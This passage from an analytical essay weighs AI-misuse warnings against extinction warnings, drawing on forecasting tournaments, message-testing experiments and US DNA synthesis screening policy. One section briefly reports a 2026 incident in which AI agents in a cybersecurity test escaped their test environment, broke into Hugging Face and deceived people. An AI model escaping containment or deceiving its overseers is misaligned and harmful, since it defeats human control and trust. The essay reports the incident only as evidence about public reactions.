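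Refusing to multiply is also a problem, because it often leads people to treat the risk as close to zero. Critics should be almost as wary of Righetti's 1.0 percent, though it is better supported because he could break it into parts and look for evidence on some of them.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. During four months of discussion in the tournament, neither side moved the other much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues would expect this if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. That explanation could also apply to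 confident sceptics.

### Newer estimates

Later numbers are mostly higher, but they come from different questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of an event at Harvard University was asked a nearly identical question beforehand, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. AI had advanced a good deal since the 2023 survey, but people who attend an event about AI and existential risk are not a representative sample, and a campaigner could get a frightening number by choosing such an audience.

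Wider definitions have a similar effect. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic within five years. But an event counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or did "civilisation-scale damage" to democracy or privacy. Since a catastrophe in this sense need not kill anybody, these figures shouldn't be compared with the tournament's.

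In late 2025, users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance that human bioengineering would cause "a biological event of high consequence" before 2030 at 7 percent. That is much higher than 0.3 percent a year, even allowing for the longer period, but the question covers epidemics in animals and plants as well as people. One forecaster complained that the announcement of a new plant disease might count as a "yes", even if bioengineering had contributed only indirectly.

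The Forecasting Research Institute also returned to the tournament's question in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A standing panel estimated the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, from any source and from AI in particular. For many questions, the panel had to assume a particular speed of AI progress. This improves on the 2022 tournament because it separates disagreements about how fast AI will develop from disagreements about how dangerous it will be.

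### Which forecasts can anyone score?

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability to this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for specialists.

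The rest of the data don't support treating that result as a reason to trust the specialists about extinction too. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Those who did well on short-term questions were as worried about the long-term risks as those who did badly.

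To reward good answers to questions beyond 2030, the institute asked participants to predict each other's forecasts as well as make their own, and paid those who came closest. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well, and many of them know each other. Their results may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views more than skill at predicting the future.

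Forecasts of biological attacks are easier to score than forecasts of extinction, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose one person puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic is almost equally likely on both views, so it would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by only five to one.

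Forecasts about the steps that lead to a disaster are easier to score, as with the Active Site trial. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such steps for extinction with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for the questions that would change their minds the most and could be answered by 2030. A speaker who names such a sign in advance gives listeners something to check, whether the warning is about a biological attack or extinction.

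Even a concrete forecast about biology can be hard to settle. The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity. In their joint article (Rees, 2021, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*), Pinker argued that an extreme kind of event that has never happened probably won't happen soon, and that few people have both the desire for senseless destruction and the skill to engineer a pathogen. Rees replied that rare disasters dominate the total risk, so a long run of years without one can be misleading.

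Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required, but the terms excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals. If they were right, Pinker had won. He and Rees immediately agreed that the evidence wasn't good enough and postponed the decision.

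According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks a laboratory leak is the more likely explanation, they agreed on a rule in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had said a leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 none had, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, a question on a prediction site, used the same test, and the typical forecaster gave a 2 percent chance that it would be met.

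So Pinker was about to win under a rule that mostly measured whether agencies were willing to commit to a conclusion. Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that winning it would not resolve the scientific question.

A suspicious epidemic in 2028 could create the same problem for the institute's 0.3 percent forecast, because people could count the deaths without knowing where the pathogen came from. The tournament partly addressed this problem in its question about laboratory leaks. A panel of experts would estimate the probability that each outbreak began with a leak, and the outbreak would count as that fraction of an event. If the same rule had applied to the bet, using Pinker's own estimate of 0.6, Rees would have won three fifths of it.

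## Which message persuades people

Most people who hear a warning about AI don't know what forecasters think of it. They tend to judge it by how easily they can picture the danger, how close it feels and whether they think anyone could prevent it. Psychologists have studied these influences for decades, mostly on topics unrelated to AI. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have also tested warnings about AI.

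### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to a description can make it seem more probable, even though extra detail can never make it more probable. In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and worried about discrimination as a student. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. Yet 85 percent of respondents chose the second, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011).

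Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Some of them blame the wording of the question, because people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "fitting". Another experiment makes the first explanation less convincing. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Each analyst saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to rule out an invasion. The group with the longer statement still gave higher estimates, presumably because the invasion gave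 a reason for the suspension.

A story about a pathogen can have the same advantage over a general warning about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe with over a million deaths in the next ten years is 4 percent. A quarter of that risk comes from pathogens, half of the pathogen risk comes from small groups, and a fifth of the small-group risk comes from the sort of person in the speaker's story, an embittered former student who works alone with a chatbot. The probability of the story is then:

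4% × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1%

The story is 40 times less probable than the general claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. But a listener might put the general claim at 2 percent, because no specific example comes to mind, and the story at 5 percent, because each step seems to lead to the next. These estimates can't both be right, since the story is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

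The story could still help this listener be more accurate. Someone who had never thought of pathogens might raise their estimate for the general claim from 2 percent to 4 percent, which is the correct figure in this example. An honest speaker can get that benefit by presenting the story as one example among many and saying that this exact sequence is unlikely. Counting cases may also help. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people make the mistake when a question asks how many out of a hundred fit each description. Here, a speaker could say that out of 1,000 possible versions of the next decade, AI causes a catastrophe in 40 and the story comes true in one.

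The conjunction fallacy is easy to misapply to the choice between misuse and extinction. A person who thinks a small group is more likely to start a deadly epidemic than AI is to kill everyone isn't making the mistake people make in the Linda problem, because neither event includes the other. Detail also makes either scenario seem more plausible without making it more likely, whether the writer describes an AI takeover month by month or a student in a rented laboratory.

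### Memory, distance and large numbers

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the *availability heuristic*. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose the first because it is easier to think of words by their first letter, but all the letters in the study are more common as the third.

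For a warning about AI, the easy example is a recent news story. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The timing suggests that the death of one identifiable person interested people in regulation more than the warning about extinction had, although searches can rise for many reasons and don't measure support for a law.

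Warnings about nuclear war seem to be a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion even though a full nuclear war had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in 1983 millions of viewers remembered bombed cities. Memories of Covid-19 could help a warning about pathogens in the same way, but they may also lead people to picture a disease about as severe as Covid when the speaker means a much worse one.

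*Psychological distance* is the feeling that something is far away in time or space, unlikely, or a matter for other people. In an early experiment, published in 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe ordinary activities they would do either the next day or a year later. The students tended to describe the distant activities by their purpose and the near ones by their physical steps. For example, they might describe reading a book next year as "broadening my horizons" and reading it tomorrow as turning pages. Later researchers inferred that people think of distant dangers abstractly and would care more if the dangers were made concrete.

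The evidence supports the first half of that inference better than the second. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans spend several minutes writing a story, with help from an AI system, about a policy problem disrupting their own lives. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story was about having to wait 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. In the other (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily routine. Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same general topic or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

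The personal stories made both problems feel closer than the expert's stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) Compared with the expert's story, they raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with irrelevant writing, they raised support for science funding by a statistically insignificant 0.10. Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed their policy questions between the two experiments, so part of the difference may come from how they measured support. The stories generally had more effect on people who knew little about the topic.

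If this carries over to AI, a speaker can make either danger feel close without changing what listeners want the government to do. The result also gives some hope to people who warn about pathogens, because listeners may be more likely to change their minds about a topic they know little about. However, neither experiment was about AI risk, and writing about oneself is more absorbing than hearing a speech.

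Large death tolls do less than one might expect to make people care. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues showed this in 1997 by asking people about aid to Rwandan refugees. Participants thought saving 4,500 lives was more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000. They were responding to the proportion of people saved, not the number. Slovic and others call this loss of sensitivity *psychophysical numbing*.

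Numbing weakens the main advantage of the extinction message, which is that extinction would be so much worse. If listeners barely feel the difference between ten million deaths and eight billion, the larger number gains the speaker little sympathy and may reduce their credibility somewhat. But the refugee experiment also suggests that the extinction message could be more persuasive, because extinction has the highest possible proportion of victims. The experiments by Schubert and colleagues are a better guide because they were about extinction itself, and few members of the public found it uniquely bad without prompting.

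### Fear needs a remedy

Frightening people reliably makes a risk seem serious, but whether they act depends partly on whether they know what to do. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones showed this at Yale in 1965 with booklets about tetanus. The more frightening booklet made students more inclined to get vaccinated, but few did so without practical information. About 28 percent of the students who were also given a campus map with the health centre marked and help planning a visit got the injection, compared with about 3 percent of those who read only a warning.

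*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes a survey experiment in which a master's student at Oxford tested the use of fear in communicating AI risk to 1,200 Americans. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) One group read nothing, and the other three each read a version of an article saying that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad people used them or because they got out of control. The fear version described only the dangers, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

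The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that support among readers of the hopeful article came less from feeling hopeful than from believing that regulation would work. Fear was still associated with more support for regulation. A speaker who wants a drastic measure, such as a pause, might therefore benefit from appealing to fear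 alone, but one who wants a regulator should probably also explain what it would do.

Johanna urges caution because this was a first study of its kind and tested many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could also explain the results. Because each article covered both misuse and loss of control, the experiment can't show which of them frightened people.

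British message testing suggests something similar. *UK Compass*, a report on voters and AI, describes a test in which people rated five policy messages continuously while the messages played. The strongest named who was responsible, what choice those people were making, what was at stake and what should be done.

Someone who warns about biological attacks has an advantage in persuading people, because the remedies are specific and easy to explain. Someone who warns about extinction can propose remedies too, such as an enforced pause or a way to shut systems down, but listeners may doubt that governments would agree to a pause, or that a shutdown would work on a system clever enough to resist it. None of these studies tested whether listeners have these doubts.

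### The closest direct test

Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to comparing the two warnings. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

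They used *best-worst scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each with a different set of four messages, and chose the most and the least compelling message in each set. Ratings tend to bunch together because a generous person can call everything persuasive, but here people had to choose between messages. Two choices also settle five of the six possible pairings in a set. If someone picks message A as best and D as worst, then A ranks above B, C and D, while B and C both rank above D. Across the survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

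The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A score of zero means people chose it as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

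This result seems to favor the misuse message, since weapons scored higher than extinction. But the theme was weapons of mass destruction in general, and a listener may react differently to a nuclear weapon and a pathogen. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from around zero. One badly written sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

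Best-worst scores are also relative, so some theme had to come last even if all six would have persuaded people. Everyone surveyed saw messages, and the survey didn't measure their opinions before and after, so it can show that people preferred one text to another but not that any text changed their minds.

The researchers asked which messages would make respondents most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, but did not observe whether they acted. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The jobs theme might therefore produce less political pressure than its winning score suggests.

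The researchers also have a stake in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and the others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted messages that would mobilise people, which gave them a reason to test carefully, but the paper also defends a strategy the foundation favours. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for their explanation that fear of death and the strangeness of the danger turn people away.

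Their survey is also more than a year old. Loss of control may have seemed more abstract in October 2025 than it does after the incidents of 2026, so extinction might no longer come last.

### People may not know what persuades them

An informal poll raises another doubt about asking people which argument they find compelling. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small surveys of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and estimated the chance again.

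One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Its introduction said it would show that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. Rankings based on how compelling people find an argument therefore deserve some suspicion.

A single paragraph of argument evidently has little effect on people's estimates. In the largest of the four surveys, 65 percent of participants gave the same estimate after reading the argument they were given, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

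The arguments that raised people's estimates most were about ordinary human behaviour getting out of hand. One was about tools capable of catastrophe, which is close to misuse. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as capable agents with the wrong goals ranked lower. This gives some support for talking about people rather than machines, even when the subject is extinction. But the largest survey had only about 45 people for each argument, and the exercise was, in the post's words, "small and scrappy", so the order could easily change in a repeat.

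An argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the post pointed out that it implied experts put the risk at about 5 percent, while the median participant had already said 11 percent. An expert estimate can reassure people who expected a higher number. The same could happen if a speaker tells an anxious audience that experts put the chance of a huge human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent a year.

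### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

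Participants read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, the headlines were about AI threatening humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

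The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing those harms.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Together, the experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines.

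The experiments are much less informative about institutions. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't include biological attacks, so warnings about extinction might still reduce concern about pathogens, or the reverse. The second possibility matters more to people who want to start with misuse and move on to extinction later.

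In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally if they occurred. Taken literally, these ratings would make human extinction about as bad as biased software. Numbness to very large harms could partly explain this, and so could the rating scale, since someone who gives misinformation an eight can rate extinction only two points higher.

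### Why some people reject the extinction message

The Center for AI Safety's statement has been popular since it appeared, although the level of agreement depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70 percent agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40 percent did. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed.

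Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on AI, and why. In that sample, 31.2 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons into themes, and one answer could contain several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Percent of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 |
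| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6 |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0 |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9 |

The most common objection, that other problems should come first, may be partly a reaction to the wording of the statement, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that those were far more serious, and others named climate change. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43.3 percent of younger people put other problems first, compared with 27.8 percent of older people.

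A warning about AI-assisted biological attacks could avoid some of these objections. It presents AI as a possible cause of pandemics, so people who already fear pandemics wouldn't have to worry about a separate risk. Nor would anyone have to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Several respondents who rejected that idea said, without being asked, that they did worry about people using AI to do harm. But this is an inference from what people said about another message. The same respondents might have found new reasons to reject a warning about pathogens, such as doubting that a chatbot could help much.

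Very few people dismissed the statement as science fiction, although Amodei and others have worried about sounding like it. Many more thought the danger was too far off, and they seem to have concluded that it needed no attention yet. People who work on AI safety would reply that preparation has to start early. The respondents answered in 2023, when one could mention Siri's poor dictation as a reason not to worry, and some may have changed their minds since.

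### What a real incident did

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research firm Engagious was holding focus groups on AI risk that summer, so it could compare reactions to warnings with and without the story. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers two rounds of dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reaction to a script as they listen. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part.

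The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced that argument with a simple account of the break-in, including how the model got out of its test environment and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable effect, with dangers that had seemed like guesswork in the first round now seeming plausible.

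This result is encouraging for people who want to talk about loss of control. One argument for leading with misuse is that it has precedents, but loss of control now has a vivid one too. It seems to have been enough for these listeners that an AI system had actually done something its makers didn't intend, even though the break-in killed nobody and was far from causing extinction.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from the break-in, because there was no control group and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Dropping the executives may have helped too. In a large survey by Anthropic (2026), only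 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed, so a warning from the head of one could put people off. Engagious could have separated some of these explanations by showing half of the August participants the old script.

Both rounds began with current problems such as jobs, children and privacy, then moved on to catastrophe. The final version ended with specific government measures. Because it included both people using AI to do catastrophic harm and AI threatening people on its own, it can't show which of the two works better. It suggests that a speaker can use both, as long as the audience first hears about problems it already recognises.

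In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures, which included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". If people will back the measures anyway, the choice of catastrophe matters less. Persuading them that extinction is possible may add little support, though it could make their existing support more intense.

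### What people already worry about

Speakers also have to consider what their audience already believes. The many surveys on this question consistently show that Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. Quinnipiac's poll found this in September 2026, as did Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, which YouGov conducted in late 2025. Its respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Their most common worries were job loss (64 percent), becoming unable to think without AI (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent).

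Anthropic would benefit if the public blamed users more than developers, but independent work has found the same order. *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. reports on an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans about 16 possible concerns. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which are all things people do with AI. Superintelligence ranked lower, although the average respondent was still at least somewhat concerned about it.

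These results don't support the biological message. People who worry about misuse seem to be thinking of scams, fake videos and surveillance, which many of them have already encountered. Biological weapons weren't among the 16 concerns, which came largely from a search of what people were saying online.

*On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, suggests that many people expect the opposite of what biosecurity experts fear. Respondents generally expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways, such as by eroding relationships. But of the problems listed, they expected AI to help most with biosecurity and pandemic prevention over the next five years. Richer respondents were even more optimistic about this. Respondents overall also ranked this area as less of a problem today than anything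 else on the list except AI itself.

The wording probably explains some of the optimism. "Pandemic prevention" describes something good, and respondents might reasonably have thought of faster vaccines. AI could well help with those and also help an attacker, so the answer doesn't show that people had considered AI-assisted attacks and dismissed them. Most had probably never thought about them. Someone who warns about pathogens therefore can't assume that an audience already afraid of AI will connect it with pathogens. An audience that associates AI with cures may even find the warning strange.

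The 272 experts in the MIT study of AI risks each chose the three kinds that most concerned them for the years to 2030, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Weapons and cyberattacks, which formed a single category, came first, but only 26.8 percent of the experts chose it. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 percent. A speaker who calls biological attacks the experts' main worry is exaggerating, since nearly three quarters left weapons out of their top three, and those who included the category may have been thinking of cyberattacks.

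Many American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, but few of them treat AI as a priority. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought so and still did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6 percent of all voters named it.

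"Don't care" is too strong, since each voter could name only two issues. Some may also think that nothing can be done, and for them, describing the remedy better would help more than describing the danger better. Other questions produce higher numbers. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years, rather than today's most important issues, makes people more likely to name a danger they expect to grow and less likely to name prices or health care.

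### The missing experiment

Searches of research preprints and the wider web turned up no 2026 experiment that directly compares a warning about AI-assisted biological attacks with a warning about human extinction. The closest studies don't separate who causes the harm from how many people die. Weapons and extinction differ in both, so a preference for one over the other might reflect either.

An experiment with four short texts could show whether the scale of a disaster or its cause makes a warning less persuasive. In two of the texts, a small group uses AI to release a pathogen, which kills ten million people in one and everyone in the other. In the other two, AI systems that nobody can control kill either ten million people or everyone. If the two extinction texts persuaded the fewest people, the problem would be scale. If the two texts about uncontrolled AI did, the problem would be the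 cause, and a speaker could talk about extinction more persuasively by describing how people might bring it about. The texts would need the same length, amount of detail and named speaker. Half the readers of each text could also read about a remedy, which would show whether one of the warnings depends on it more.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If one text raised support for a law from 60 percent to 65, researchers would need about 1,470 people per text for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 5,900 for all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly twice as many. A fifth group that read nothing would show whether any of the texts changed minds, and a second survey a month later would show whether the change lasted. The texts about pathogens could leave out all details of method, to avoid an attention hazard and to match the other two texts, which would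 have to be equally vague.

All of these studies recruited members of the public, and Soares's stories about politicians can't replace an experiment, so researchers would need to test the messages on officials separately.

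## Which message leads to action

If misuse is the more actionable danger, warnings about it should have led to more laws, budgets and company rules than warnings about extinction. Nobody has tested the two messages on officials, but what officials did after hearing them is mostly public. Their reasons are harder to establish. Governments sometimes state which danger a measure is meant to address. More often, the only evidence is that a warning came first, and officials may already have been planning the measure.

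### Synthesis screening before and after the AI warnings

Synthesis screening has the longest documented record. Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. A company that screens compares each order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Many companies keep records so that investigators could trace a threat back to its source.

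Worry about DNA orders began long before chatbots. In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had made a live virus from its published genetic sequence, and one of them told the New York Times that the work was meant as a warning about terrorists. Companies then began to screen orders voluntarily, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended common standards and suggested tying research money to the use of suppliers that met them. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and published a draft of much broader guidance in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

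President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 was supposed to make following this advice a condition of funding. Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and told funding agencies to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The announcement of OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) says the framework "helps manage the risks of AI". The government itself therefore stated the link between a warning about AI-assisted misuse and this measure.

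It is less clear whose warning mattered. Amodei testified to the Senate on 25 July 2023, but members of both chambers had already introduced bills on gene synthesis on 18 and 21 July, according to the timeline in Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). One of the sponsors, Representative Anna Eshoo, had urged White House officials in October 2022 to address the biosecurity risks of AI. The remedy had been available for 17 years, so worry about AI most likely gave it a deadline and some urgency.

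The connection with AI then became a weakness. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which, as Mehta and Hopkins note, put the framework's standing in doubt. The funding condition was due to start on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to replace the framework by August and produce a strategy by November for buyers without federal money. The May order was about the safety of biological research, although the administration's AI plan that July also listed screening as a priority. Officials missed both deadlines. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues reported that some academic researchers no longer knew which rules applied to them.

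Meanwhile, Congress had taken up the idea again on 29 January 2026, when the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The Senate sent it to its commerce committee (U.S. Congress, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

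The link between AI and this bill is mostly inferred. In a statement from Senator Cotton's office, Klobuchar justified the bill by saying that genetic material "could be misused, including to create bioweapons", which would be true without AI. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to a national commission on biotechnology. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says it builds on both Biden's AI order and Trump's order on biological research.

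In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of DNA synthesis orders mandatory. Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of DNA companies also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, helped organise the letter. The full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), cites rapid progress in AI as the reason for urgency. But the signatories call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", which let people who disagree about AI sign the same letter.

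The White House issued its replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the terms. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. The suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify their screening. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, two and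 a half years after the date set for Biden's version.

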